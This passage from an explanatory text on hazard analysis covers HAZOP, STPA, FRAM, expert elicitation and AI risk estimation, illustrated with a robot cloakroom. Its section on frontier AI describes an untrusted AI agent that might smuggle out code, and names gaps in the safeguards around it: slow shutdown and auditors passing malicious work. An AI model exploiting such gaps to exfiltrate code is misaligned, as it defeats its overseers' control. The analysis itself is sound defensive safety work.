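A HAZOP of a large plant can take weeks, and participants' attention fades well before the end. The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is a related but quicker method. The team looks at whole subsystems or activities, and the facilitator works through a short list of broad headings such as equipment failure, human error, loss of power and emergencies. Under each heading, participants complete questions that begin "What if" or "How could", such as "What if the power fails while 300 coats are in the containers?" The team notes existing safeguards and refers anything serious for more detailed analysis. SWIFT suits an early workshop, when the design is too vague to divide into sections. However, its broad headings leave more to the participants, which makes it closer to the free discussion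 that the engineers wanted to escape.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes several accidents that a search for broken parts would miss. One is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected contact with the ground. The same sensors gave false signals while the legs were unfolding. This was expected behaviour, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. The programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software registered the false signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

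Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has argued for years that such accidents are becoming more common. Leveson (2026) writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that software does not wear out. It causes accidents by doing what its developers intended in a situation where that is dangerous, and she traces most software-related losses to mistakes in the requirements. She makes a similar point about operators, who now mostly supervise automation. Many of their errors come from confusion about the state of the system rather than random slips.

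Her remedy is to treat safety as a control problem. In systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, a controller can be a person, a program or a department. It issues commands, called control actions, to a process and receives feedback from it. It also has a process model, which is its belief about the current state of the process. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, describes the lander crash this way. The unsafe control action was the computer's command to disable the thrusters while the spacecraft was still in the air. The computer issued it because the feedback indicated a touchdown, which made its process model wrongly place the spacecraft on the ground.

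The analysis has four steps. Analysts first agree on the losses that the people involved refuse to accept, such as a death, and on the hazards that could bring them about. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands whom and what information comes back. In the third step, they take every control action in the diagram and look for four ways in which it could lead to a hazard:

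- the controller does not give the command;
- the controller gives it;
- the command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- the command stops too soon or lasts too long.

Finally, analysts write loss scenarios for each unsafe control action. A loss scenario explains how a reasonable controller could come to act unsafely, or how a correct command could fail to take effect.

### Robots in front of the fire exit

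In both simulators and in tests with real robots, robots broke the Bristol rule that none may enter the red zone at the fire exit. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* reports five trials with real robots in an arena 3.7 metres square, laid out as a small cloakroom. Five robots wandered at random until they found one of three containers, then carried it, still wandering, to a strip along one wall. In these 200-second trials, a robot was in the red zone for 73 seconds on average, and two or more were in the amber zone around it for 44 seconds. In the more detailed simulator, the figures were 46 seconds for the red zone and 11 for the amber. The tape marking the zones on the floor was there for the researchers and did not affect the robots.

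Suppose a team had done a HAZOP on the design before any robot ran. The analysis is invented, but the facts about the robots come from the Bristol papers. The function is "robots bring containers to guests and keep the exit clear".

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Robots near the exit do not get away | Two robots keep moving aside for each other | Make one of them wait for a random time |
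| More | More robots near the exit than the designers intended | Random wandering takes robots into every corner | Mark the exit in a way the robots can detect |
| Other than | Robots go to the exit instead of the collection point | The robots follow guests' phones, and the guests are at the exit | Cancel deliveries to anyone near the exit |
| Part of | Only some robots leave when the operator tells them to | The others are out of radio range | Have robots pass the message on |
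| Late | Robots clear the exit after the crowd arrives | Robots finish their deliveries before they respond | Let a clearing order interrupt a delivery |

The "other than" row is the most useful one. When a fire alarm sounds, the guests head for the exit, and because the robots track guests by their phones, any robot carrying a guest's coat may follow that guest there. The crowding gets worse the better the robots do their job. The "no" row has some support from the Bristol simulations, where the robots were avoiding obstacles or each other more often than they were searching, picking up or dropping off. The team worried that this could lead to livelock, in which robots keep making way for one another and none gets anywhere.

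STPA on the same hazard starts from the loss, which is a death or an injury. The hazard is that robots occupy the escape route when people need it. STPA defines a hazard more narrowly than usual, as a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst conditions outside the system. The definition excludes the fire itself, because the cloakroom's designers cannot rule it out. A robot parked in the doorway is a hazard even when there is no fire, because it could block people's escape if one broke out. Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that robots must stay out of the escape route.

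The analysts then draw the control structure. The event company is at the top, because it hires the operator and sets the rules of the job. The operator can stop the swarm, and chooses beforehand how many robots to run and how fast. Each robot's program controls its wheels and lifting platform. The robots report back to the operator, but Abeywickrama and colleagues allow a robot to share information with an operator's terminal only within 5 metres. An arrow runs from the venue's fire alarm to the guests, but none runs from the alarm to the robots.

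Here are the four questions, applied to the operator's command to stop the swarm:

| Type of unsafe control action | In the cloakroom |
|---|---|
| Not given | An alarm sounds and the operator lets deliveries continue, so robots follow the guests to the exit |
| Given | The operator stops every robot while two are in the red zone, and they stay there |
| Wrong time or order | The operator stops the robots before ordering them away from the exit |
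| Wrong duration | The operator restarts the robots while guests are still leaving |

The second row shows how an emergency stop, which a team might well write into the requirements as a safeguard, could block the door. A loss scenario has to explain why a sensible operator would press the button at that moment. Perhaps the screen shows each robot's last reported position, and the two at the exit have been out of range since they got there. In the Bristol trials, even the laboratory's own camera system lost track of a robot for up to 22.8 seconds. For the first row, the explanation may be that the company expects a written reason for every stoppage, or that the operator is dealing with four robots that have asked for help at once, which the requirements permit. The scenarios lead to further requirements: a robot must clear the exit zone before it stops, the alarm must reach the robots without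 going through the operator, and the operator must be free to halt deliveries without asking anyone.

A HAZOP team could also have found the problem with the stop button if it had applied guide words to the stop signal. But HAZOP tends to focus people on crowding, direction and pace on the floor, while STPA focuses them on commands, beliefs and staff rules. STPA is a slightly awkward fit for a swarm. Robots that get in each other's way are not commanding one another, so a diagram of commands leaves out this interference unless somebody remembers to add it. Neither method could have produced the figure of 73 seconds, which required a test.

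The Bristol team proposes putting a Bluetooth beacon at the fire exit and having the robots avoid it. Analysts can ask the same questions about this remedy. A robot that receives no beacon signal will behave as though no exit were nearby, so if the beacon's battery died, the robots would return to the door even though each was working as designed.

Leveson and Thomas claim that, in all the comparisons they mention, STPA found every scenario that the older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. However, they developed the method, and they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops. Leveson is more cautious in the summary of her 2026 article, writing that scientific evaluations and comparisons with traditional tools "are beginning". Trials in which separate teams analyse the same system are better evidence than either statement.

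### Adding people and organisations

Analysts can extend a control structure as far up as they choose, to managers, regulators and lawmakers. Leveson uses the explosion at the Texas City oil refinery to show why they should. The refinery had an undersized blowout drum and alarms that did not work, and managers had put off maintenance and discouraged staff from reporting safety problems upwards. Leveson sorts the causes of accidents into three levels: the events, the conditions that directly produced them, and the systemic reasons for those conditions, such as complacency or production pressure. The events are usually specific to one accident, while the systemic reasons recur across a whole industry. SOTEC is based on much the same observation, but analysts using STPA find the systemic reasons by looking for missing or ineffective controls.

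The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, looks at how ordinary variations in work combine, rather than at faulty commands. Analysts describe everyday work as a set of functions, each with up to six aspects: input, output, preconditions, resources, time and control. The output of one function may be a precondition of another. The analysts then consider how each function varies on an ordinary day and which variations could reinforce each other. At the cloakroom, the doors might open ten minutes late, so guests arrive in a rush. The attendant skips the explanation of where to stand, and the robots slow down for the people in their way. Together, these variations could fill the floor in front of the exit, even though none of them is a failure.

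The networked hazard analysis and risk management system (Net-HARMS), by Dallat, Salmon and Goode, analyses a system through its tasks. *Development of Rasmussen's risk management framework for analysing multi-level sociotechnical influences* (Brady and Naikar, 2022) describes it as a combination of hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a job down into goals and sub-tasks, and an existing technique for predicting human error. Analysts link the tasks into a network and check each one against a fixed list of ways it can go wrong. Someone may leave the task out, do it at the wrong time, do it badly or pass on the wrong information. The analysts then follow each failure into the connected tasks. For instance, if the venue forgets to tell the cloakroom about a fire drill, the operator may assume that the next alarm is a drill too.

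In a related approach, broken links, analysts map who tells whom what, then delete one communication link at a time and work out the consequences. Paul Salmon and his colleagues have used this kind of forecasting on future road systems that an advanced AI would manage. Nobody has built such a system, so the analysts' map of its network is a guess. Brady and Naikar think Net-HARMS and broken links are designed for foreseeable risks in existing systems and do not account for unpredictable events in future ones. The road studies apply the methods beyond that use, and they are probably better at showing which connections a future system would depend on than at predicting its accidents.

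Few developers of autonomous systems seem to look this widely. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, reviewed 22 demonstration projects supported by a University of York programme, ranging from fruit-picking robots to unmanned ships. Only one, on an AI system for the Welsh Ambulance Service, used a method for understanding the wider work system. Its researchers observed and interviewed people, then organised what they learned under six elements: people, tasks, tools and technology, the physical environment, the organisation and the external environment. Three other projects used STPA, one in quarrying, one in manufacturing and one on a self-driving vehicle, which also used FRAM.

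Preston and colleagues want developers to show that the interactions between the technology and the rest of the work are acceptably safe, as well as showing that the algorithm performs well. They call this human-centred assurance. For the cloakroom, it would mean evidence about staffing, training and how the operator works with the venue's fire marshals. Consulting users is not enough to make a project human-centred. One driving project built software to predict how drivers would take back control from the car, involved users in its evaluation and called the result human-centred. The reviewers disagreed because it did not consider the wider system.

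Their review gives good evidence of what developers leave out of their analyses, but little evidence that this narrowness does harm. They write that the fruit-picking project listed hazards with severity scores, but that they could not tell whether its developers had considered the full system. They conclude that some hazards could be missing, but do not name one. They had not yet developed the assurance framework itself, and planned to base it on a wider literature review, followed by focus groups and consensus exercises.

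### Applying STPA to frontier AI

Mylius demonstrates the method on an AI company that lets a capable but untrusted AI agent do research on the company's computers. The agent might try to smuggle out valuable code, so the company surrounds it with monitoring software, human auditors and a team that can shut it down. Mylius drew all of these as a control structure and asked the four questions about the commands that pass between them. Among other failures, Mylius found that the team might be slow to shut the system down after an attempted theft, and that an auditor might pass a malicious piece of work as trustworthy. Tests of the AI model alone would probably not reveal either, because both are failures of the safeguards and the people who run them.

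He carried one of 18 hazards and one of six losses through the full analysis. The set-up came from a published sketch of a safety case, not a company's real arrangements, and he says that a trial on a real system with its developers' help would be especially valuable. He suggests that a company wanting to try the method have one or two people learn it, which should take a few weeks for someone who already works in system safety. They would draw the control structure with help from people who know the system, derive the scenarios, compare them with the hazards that the company's current techniques had found, and track the cost.

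With this method, one or two analysts do most of the imagining at their desks, and the workshop is mainly for experts to correct the diagram and review the list. This saves the experts' time and prevents the loudest participant from choosing the topic, but it makes the result depend heavily on the analysts.

Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in response to the common complaint that STPA is slow and bureaucratic. Two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying the method to the reliability of a service. They estimated that the defects they found would have allowed the company to prevent at least four major incidents if the analysis had been done beforehand. The estimate was made in hindsight and concerns reliability rather than safety, but the study took modest effort. Mylius also expects that dividing the analysis into small, documented steps will make it easier to hand part of the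 work to language models.

Critics also complain that STPA's results are subjective because it yields no probabilities. Mylius replies that data on severe AI risks are so sparse that qualitative expert judgment may be the best available. Touzet and colleagues also want to adapt FMEA and STPA to advanced AI, but they would have analysts build each scenario so that they can later attach numbers to its steps.

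### What the diagram leaves out

The most serious objection to all these methods is that people who search a model will not find what the model omits. Leveson and Thomas's own collection of accidents includes an example. A car rental company on the coast of Washington State had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the motion of the ferries triggered the device. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

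STPA would bring an analyst very close to this scenario. "The device disables the car" is a control action, and one of the four questions leads to "the device disables the car although nobody is stealing it". The analyst then has to think of something other than a thief that could move a parked car, and nothing in a diagram of the car and its electronics suggests a boat. The systematic part of the method ends before this last step. Innes, Ireland and colleagues (2023), in *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation*, quote an earlier description of the step as "the usual 'magic' one".

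Defenders reply that every way of looking for hazards leaves things out, and that a diagram at least makes the omissions visible. The handbook describes a system as an abstraction, in a passage that the software foundation Eclipse reproduces, and analysts can move the system's boundary when somebody objects to it. People who discuss hazards without a diagram also limit what they consider, but they don't draw those limits.

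Researchers have also tried to make the fourth step more systematic. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for loss scenarios, partly to help newcomers who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can check a set of scenarios for gaps. Innes and colleagues look for ways a design's assumptions could fail. Their example is a car that locks its doors when it is moving and unlocks them when it is not, and that detects movement by pulses from wheel sensors. They prove that the doors stay locked while the car is moving if three assumptions hold, and then break each assumption in turn. Two fail through ordinary faults, a lost sensor signal and a lost door signal. The third, that a moving car's wheels are turning, is false when the car slides on ice, and they use a driving simulator to search for conditions that make it false. So far they have tried this method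 only on the door lock, which they chose for its simplicity.

This is a good reply where somebody has written the assumption down, but it is weaker at the start of the analysis. Mylius takes his list of hazards from a threat model he assumes the company already has, and he places the internet outside the boundary of the system. If the threat model came from the kind of unstructured workshop he criticises, the systematic part never covers the hazards that workshop missed. He recommends STPA as a complement to existing techniques and a check on their coverage, which is easier to defend than using it alone.

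Brady and Naikar worry about built-in categories for the same reason that Boyarskaya and colleagues worry about checklists, and they see the lack of a fixed list of causes as a strength of an older framework by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. They also doubt that designers can foresee every situation, and would put more effort into helping the people at the scene adapt. In the cloakroom, that might mean an operator who can always see where the robots are and is free to act on that information. Designers still have to decide what the operator's screen shows, and imagining a few emergencies beforehand helps them do so.

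The missing arrow from the fire alarm to the robots is easy to overlook. A robotics engineer could leave the fire alarm out of the cloakroom diagram and still fill in every cell of every table based on it. Mylius recommends showing control diagrams to people who do not know the system well, so that they can understand it quickly. Their questions may be just as useful to the people who drew the diagram. A fire warden who saw the cloakroom diagram, for example, would probably soon ask what the robots do when the alarm goes off.

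## Scoring experts and combining their estimates

Accident patterns and control diagrams both give a team more scenarios, but they don't show which ones to deal with first. The event company behind the cloakroom might have money for watertight containers or for a radio link from the fire alarm to the robots, but not for both. A list that includes "guest slips on dripped water" and "robots block the exit during an alarm" does not help it choose. People who take the quantitative view want experts to attach probabilities to scenarios, and to check those experts against known facts before relying on them.

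### Why put numbers on scenarios

Suppose the venue has two alarms a year. In the Bristol trials, a robot was in the red zone at the exit for 73 of 200 seconds, or about 37% of the time. If the experts put the chance that the robots fail to clear the door before the crowd arrives at 20%, and the chance that the blockage then injures somebody at 5%, the blocked exit would cause roughly 2 × 0.37 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.007, injuries a year. Thirty rainy events a year, with a 1% chance of a bad slip at each, would cause 0.3, about forty times as many.

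The sum doesn't decide the matter, because a blocked exit in a real fire could kill a dozen people. It does show the company how much worse the fire injuries would have to be before the radio link became the better purchase. It also shows which guess to work on. Nobody on the team has much basis for the 5%, and if the true figure is 50%, the gap shrinks from forty to four. (All the inputs are invented except the 37%.)

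Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) add in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that numerical predictions are easier to test than verbal ones. Almost any later figure would fit a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase the damage from cyberattacks, but analysts who predict a tenfold increase have to review their model if the yearly totals hardly change. Numbers also let regulators set limits. American aviation rules, for example, require that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

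On the quantitative view, a venue should test its experts, just as it tests its smoke detectors. The obvious alternatives are weak. Weighting experts equally assumes that they all know the subject equally well. Weighting them by their self-ratings rewards self-promotion, and *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021), a review of elicitation methods, cites findings that women rated their own expertise lower than men did.

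### Delphi and IDEA

In a Delphi study, the experts answer the same questions separately and anonymously. The organisers then send everyone the spread of answers and the reasons for them, without names, and each expert can revise their answers. They repeat this for a planned number of rounds. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to the most senior person or the majority. The feedback also clears up apparent disagreements, such as when two experts have read a definition differently. However, an expert who sees that everyone else said 10% may move towards 10% without having learned anything.

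The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps the experts' estimates separate but lets them talk. Each expert first looks into the question and answers alone. The group then discusses the answers with a facilitator, and each expert privately gives a second estimate. The analyst combines the second estimates mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree.

In IDEA, experts also answer each question in four steps, a format meant to reduce overconfidence. They give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how confident they are that the true value lies between the two limits. For example, an engineer estimating how many seconds the robots will take to clear the exit might answer 10, 90 and 30, with 80% confidence in the range. Having to name a bad case may prompt the engineer to consider problems such as a robot with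 a flat battery.

Neither procedure by itself reveals whether an expert's "80% sure" deserves belief.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, directly measures how well calibrated experts are. Besides the questions that the team needs answered, the experts answer seed questions whose answers are known to the analyst but not to them. For each one, an expert usually gives three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the two middle bins and 5% in the highest.

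The calibration score compares this pattern with what happened. Following the notation of Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, let *N* be the number of seed questions, *s* the share of true answers that fell in each bin, and *p* the expected share. The analyst computes

$$T = 2N \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

and looks up how often a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom would be at least as large as *T*. The resulting probability is the calibration score. Roughly, it is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly through bad luck, so a score near zero means that luck is a poor excuse.

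An expert could get a good calibration score with very wide ranges that are useless to anybody, so Cooke added an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at both ends. If *r* is the share of this interval that each of the expert's bins takes up, the information score for the question is

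$$\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

An expert's information score is high when the expert puts the middle 90% of their probability into a small part of the interval considered for a question. The analyst averages this score over the questions and weights each expert in proportion to calibration times information. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.

Suppose three invented experts answer ten seed questions for the cloakroom. One question asks how many seconds the foyer took to clear in last year's fire drill, and the answer was 70. The experts gave values ranging from 10 to 110, so the extended interval runs from 0 to 120. For simplicity, assume that the other nine questions produce the same information scores as this one.

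| | Cloakroom manager | Fire officer | Swarm engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 50% and 95% values for the drill | 30, 60, 110 | 40, 60, 80 | 10, 15, 20 |
| True answers in each bin, lowest to highest | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.19 | 0.70 | 1.98 |
| Calibration × information | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.004 |
| Weight | 37% | 62% | 1% |

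The engineer's narrow ranges are about ten times as informative as the manager's, but six of the ten true answers fell outside them, and the engineer's calibration score is several hundred times lower. Calibration usually has more effect on the weights because it can vary much more than informativeness. A calibration cut-off of 0.05 would remove the engineer and give the other two experts weights of 37% and 63%.

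The weights then apply to the questions the workshop is trying to answer. Suppose the manager estimates a 2% chance that a robot is blocking the exit when the crowd arrives, the fire officer 10% and the engineer 0.1%. The simple average is about 4%. The weighted average, which excludes the engineer, is 7%.

Ten questions are not many, though. If one of the two true answers above the fire officer's range had fallen just inside it, the officer's calibration score would have been 0.71 and the weight 79%.

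### Whether the weights help

The scores seem to detect expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which Cooke and Louis Goossens gave technical questions to teachers at a training institution and to their students. The teachers did significantly better on both scores.

Cooke and Goossens also compared performance weights, equal weights and the single best expert in 45 studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in 44 studies and beat both alternatives in 27. However, Cooke and Goossens judged the results by calibration times information, the same product that sets the performance weights, so the comparison may have favoured their own method.

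A fairer test sets the weights on some of the seed questions and scores the combination on the rest. Abigail Colson and Cooke published a large cross-validation of this kind in 2017. Performance weights still beat equal weights in most studies, but by less than before. They lost some accuracy on the questions held back, where equal weights were better calibrated, and their advantage came from narrower ranges. Colson and Cooke also still scored the combinations by calibration times information, so a team that cares mainly about not being surprised has less reason to prefer performance weights than the overall result suggests.

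Calleo mentions two other criticisms. The calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, so an expert may be able to improve it by reporting something other than what they believe, and the weights depend on which seed questions the analyst picks. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) points out that the method often gives all the weight to one person. A team that invited a manager, a fire officer and an engineer because they know different things may end up using only the fire officer's opinion.

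Calleo is concerned about seed questions that resemble one another. The formula treats each question as a separate test, but ten questions about the same wet winter are closer to one test. If that winter was unusual, every expert errs in the same direction. In Calleo's simulations with ten seed questions, the classical score fell below 0.05 for 2.9% of perfectly calibrated experts when the questions were independent, and for 14.3% when they were strongly related. With 100 strongly related questions, this rose to 68%. Calleo proposes a correction that counts related questions as fewer. In three real social-science studies, it reduced 18 to 21 seed questions to the equivalent of 11 to 13.

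For an autonomous system, relevance is a bigger problem than any of these. The fire officer has shown good judgment about crowds and drills, but it is only an assumption that this judgment carries over to robots in a crowd. No seed question can test that assumption until some robots have been put in one.

### What 272 experts thought about AI

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a very large Delphi study on AI, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and asked them about 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the answers and the anonymous comments. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts.

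For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts scored each risk once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments take no further measures specific to AI, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts.

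Under business as usual, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Pragmatic mitigations lowered it to 12%. With those mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

The study was meant to set priorities but did so only loosely. The five most severe risks had average scores between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, which is nearly a tie. A simple ranking would have hidden this, so the scores were useful even without a clear winner. The order also changed with the question. Overreliance on AI came 20th by severity but eighth when experts named the three risks that worried them most.

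The percentages are harder to trust than the ranking. Saeri and colleagues say that they "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Their experts study AI risk, but that does not show that they forecast accurately. People who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues, and each expert rated the risks in their own specialty. Long-range forecasting studies have found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. The panel's figures are also averages, with no seed questions used to weight the experts' answers. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short, so the experts may have imagined different policies.

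Readers can easily miss these cautions. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the study, has a heading that gives 18 of the 24 risks as ones that "carry" a probability of at least 10%. The words "experts judged" appear in the sentence below it, where a hurried reader will miss them.

### Estimating what AI adds to each step

Murray, Barrett and colleagues ask experts for something narrower than the chance of a catastrophe. Their method, which they published in December 2025, breaks a scenario into steps and asks how much AI assistance changes each one. They developed it for AI-assisted cyberattacks, and it has six stages:

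1. Choose a few representative scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate all of these for a world without useful AI, mostly from past incidents.
4. Choose a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks for AI systems, that is relevant to each step.
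5. Ask experts how the estimates change as AI systems solve harder tasks on the benchmark.
6. Combine the answers by simulation into a range for the yearly damage.

In the fifth stage, the experts look at about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they assume it is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve and estimate, for instance, how likely a criminal group with full access to that system would be to develop a certain kind of malware. They answer using IDEA's four-step question, then revise their estimates after a discussion in which experienced forecasters question their reasoning. An analyst can then use a new system's benchmark score to get a new estimate without calling the experts back.

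Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, and language models playing the part of experts gave estimates for all nine. In seven scenarios, the modeled risk was higher with the AI systems of the time than without them. The human experts' confidence varied considerably. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot go above 100%. They also disagreed more when the benchmark tasks were harder. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

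In one small check, the researchers secretly altered three of the twelve baseline probabilities they sent to a single expert reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This shows that the reviewer had firm opinions about the baseline, but not that the opinions were right or that anyone can judge the effect of AI systems that do not exist yet.

Multiplying the chances of the steps, as in the cloakroom example, is safe only if each estimate already takes account of the steps before it and of anything that affects several steps at once. A crowded evening in the cloakroom makes robots more likely to be near the door and the operator more likely to be busy, so estimates made for an average evening would understate the danger. In cyberattacks, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026),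 in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, find that most current models assume independence. Modelling the links takes many more estimates, since five parameters have ten possible pairs and ten parameters have 45.

The September 2026 paper by Jackson and colleagues draws on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The participants thought that meaningful estimates need people who know both the risk domain and how AI is developing, and that such people are very scarce. The work is also slow. In the December 2025 method, one scenario could take an expert up to a month of part-time work. Jackson and colleagues expect knowledge of AI to spread, which would ease the shortage. Forecasters with good records might fill some of the gap, but participants doubted whether they could judge highly technical steps.

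The cloakroom has the same problem on a smaller scale. A panel would probably have to include both people who understand robot swarms and people who understand how four hundred tired guests behave at midnight, and hope that they learn enough from each other during the discussion.

### Probability or plausibility

Scenario planners such as Rafael Ramírez and Cynthia Selin object to putting probabilities on scenarios of this kind. A probability needs a basis, such as a record of similar cases, and an unprecedented system has none. An expert who is asked for a number will still supply one, and after an analyst has averaged it with eight others and run it through a simulation, it looks like a measurement. On this view, the right question is whether a scenario is plausible. Winter and colleagues took this position when they declined to ask the Bristol engineers for probabilities.

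Each step that a group adds to a story makes it less probable but more useful to a designer. "Somebody gets hurt at the cloakroom" is far more likely than the full account of the wet coat, the dripping container and the missing mop, but it doesn't help anyone design a container. A team that ranked its scenarios by probability alone would therefore favour the vague ones.

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that a more detailed model may give a "false sense of accuracy" when evidence is thin.

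Those who favor numerical estimates reply that plausibility is an unstated probability. A team that buys a drip tray but ignores the chance of a meteorite has judged a leak more likely than a meteorite strike. If the team drops a scenario as implausible, it has in effect decided that the scenario's probability is below some threshold, but nobody can check the threshold or notice that two members had different ones in mind. An expert who is very unsure can give a very wide range, which shows the uncertainty that declining to give a number would hide.

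This reply is strong against the way many teams use "plausible", as a filter for what to ignore, but weaker against the more careful use, in which a scenario is plausible if its steps are consistent with one another and with what people know. A team can judge whether the scenario of robots following guests' phones to the fire exit is plausible in that sense without any idea how often it would happen. But a team with twenty coherent scenarios and money to deal with five also needs some view of which are more likely or more harmful, and it is better to write that view down.

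Part of the dispute can be tested by experiment. One panel could sort a set of scenarios into plausible and implausible, and a second panel could estimate the probability of each. If the second panel put nearly all the plausible scenarios above some threshold, such as 1%, and nearly all the others below it, then calling a scenario plausible would amount to saying that its probability is above that threshold. If the two judgments were only loosely related, the scenario planners would be right that plausibility and probability are different things.

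A different test would show whether the numbers are worth having. Before a system's first trials, experts would forecast things that happen often enough to count, such as how long robots will spend in the red zone or how many times an hour an operator will have to step in. They would also sort the same events by plausibility, and the team would compare both the forecasts and the sorting with the results. If the experts' ranges contained the true values about as often as they claimed, and their forecasts beat a crude estimate based on older robots, the objection that the numbers are falsely precise would be much weaker for similar systems. Murray, Barrett and colleagues plan something similar for cyberattacks by registering predictions before studies that compare people working with and without AI.

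Tests of this kind can't check estimates of the rarest harms. There won't be enough cloakroom fires to show whether 0.007 injuries a year was right, and a panel that forecasts traffic jams among robots well may still be poor at forecasting deaths. For those cases, Jackson and colleagues suggest that if several models with different assumptions disagree about the yearly damage but agree on which safeguard reduces it most, that agreement may be enough to act on. The event company could try this with its own calculation by changing each guess within reason and seeing whether the radio link or the watertight containers are still the best choice.

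## Bringing in people other than the designers

The manager, fire officer and engineer on the invented cloakroom panel can only estimate the chances of scenarios already on the list. People who favour participation expect the list to have the same gaps, whoever scores it, if only the system's designers and their usual advisers write it. They want guests, cleaners, door staff and others who will live with the system to help write it.

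Their argument starts from the picture that designers of a public machine share of the person who will use it and of an ordinary day. In the Bristol requirements, for example, the floor is dry, and the guest has a phone with Bluetooth switched on and hands over something that weighs less than 2 kg. These assumptions are reasonable, and most guests probably fit them. But an engineer who has just heard about the Uber crash will look for the same failure in a cloakroom full of such guests, and an analyst who draws the control structure will give the guest a phone. Inviting more engineers or holding a longer meeting does not help if everybody in the room has the same guest in mind.

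Designers can still consider people unlike themselves. The Bristol engineers, all able-bodied, thought of guests with visual impairments. But designers find it harder to know which details of another person's evening matter.

The choice of who runs an assessment is also political. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024) point out in *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI* that whoever runs an assessment decides which harms to look for. European law leaves much of the search for "reasonably foreseeable risks" from AI to the companies that provide it. Kieslich and colleagues share the worry that these companies will concentrate on the risks least disruptive to their business, as an event company would if it discussed batteries rather than shift lengths.

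### Shared pictures and sociotechnical imaginaries

Much of this comes from science and technology studies, a field in which sociologists, historians and anthropologists study how scientists and engineers work. In the early 1990s, the French sociologist Madeleine Akrich wrote that designers build a "script" into an object, a set of guesses about who will use it and how. The British sociologist Brian Wynne studied sheep farmers in Cumbria after fallout from the Chernobyl accident contaminated their hills. Government scientists expected the contamination to pass quickly, partly because they relied on research about a different kind of soil. The farmers could not have measured the radiation, but they knew the land and how sheep graze on it. The scientists made little use of that knowledge.

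Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim studied shared pictures on a larger scale. They use the term sociotechnical imaginaries for visions of a desirable future that a group shares, its institutions act on, and its members expect science and technology to bring about. Comparing nuclear power in the United States and South Korea, they found that the two governments had different ideas of what could go wrong with much the same technology. American officials pictured a dangerous force that a responsible government would contain, while South Korean officials pictured a way to develop the nation.

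An imaginary belongs to a group and is mostly about what the group hopes will happen. It is easy to confuse with sociotechnical imagination, which is a person's skill at foreseeing failures. The two are connected because people who share an imaginary may stop looking for certain failures. If everyone at a robotics company pictures a future without cloakroom queues or staff, few of them will ask what the attendants did besides fetch coats. An attendant may be the only person who notices that a guest is too drunk to go home alone. Sonja Rattay's doctoral thesis examines how such imaginaries influence design practice and designers' understanding of ethics.

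Outsiders, like designers, have preconceived ideas about how autonomous systems could fail, and some of these ideas come from films. Outsiders improve a workshop only if their ideas differ from the designers' in a useful way.

### Asking people to write the story

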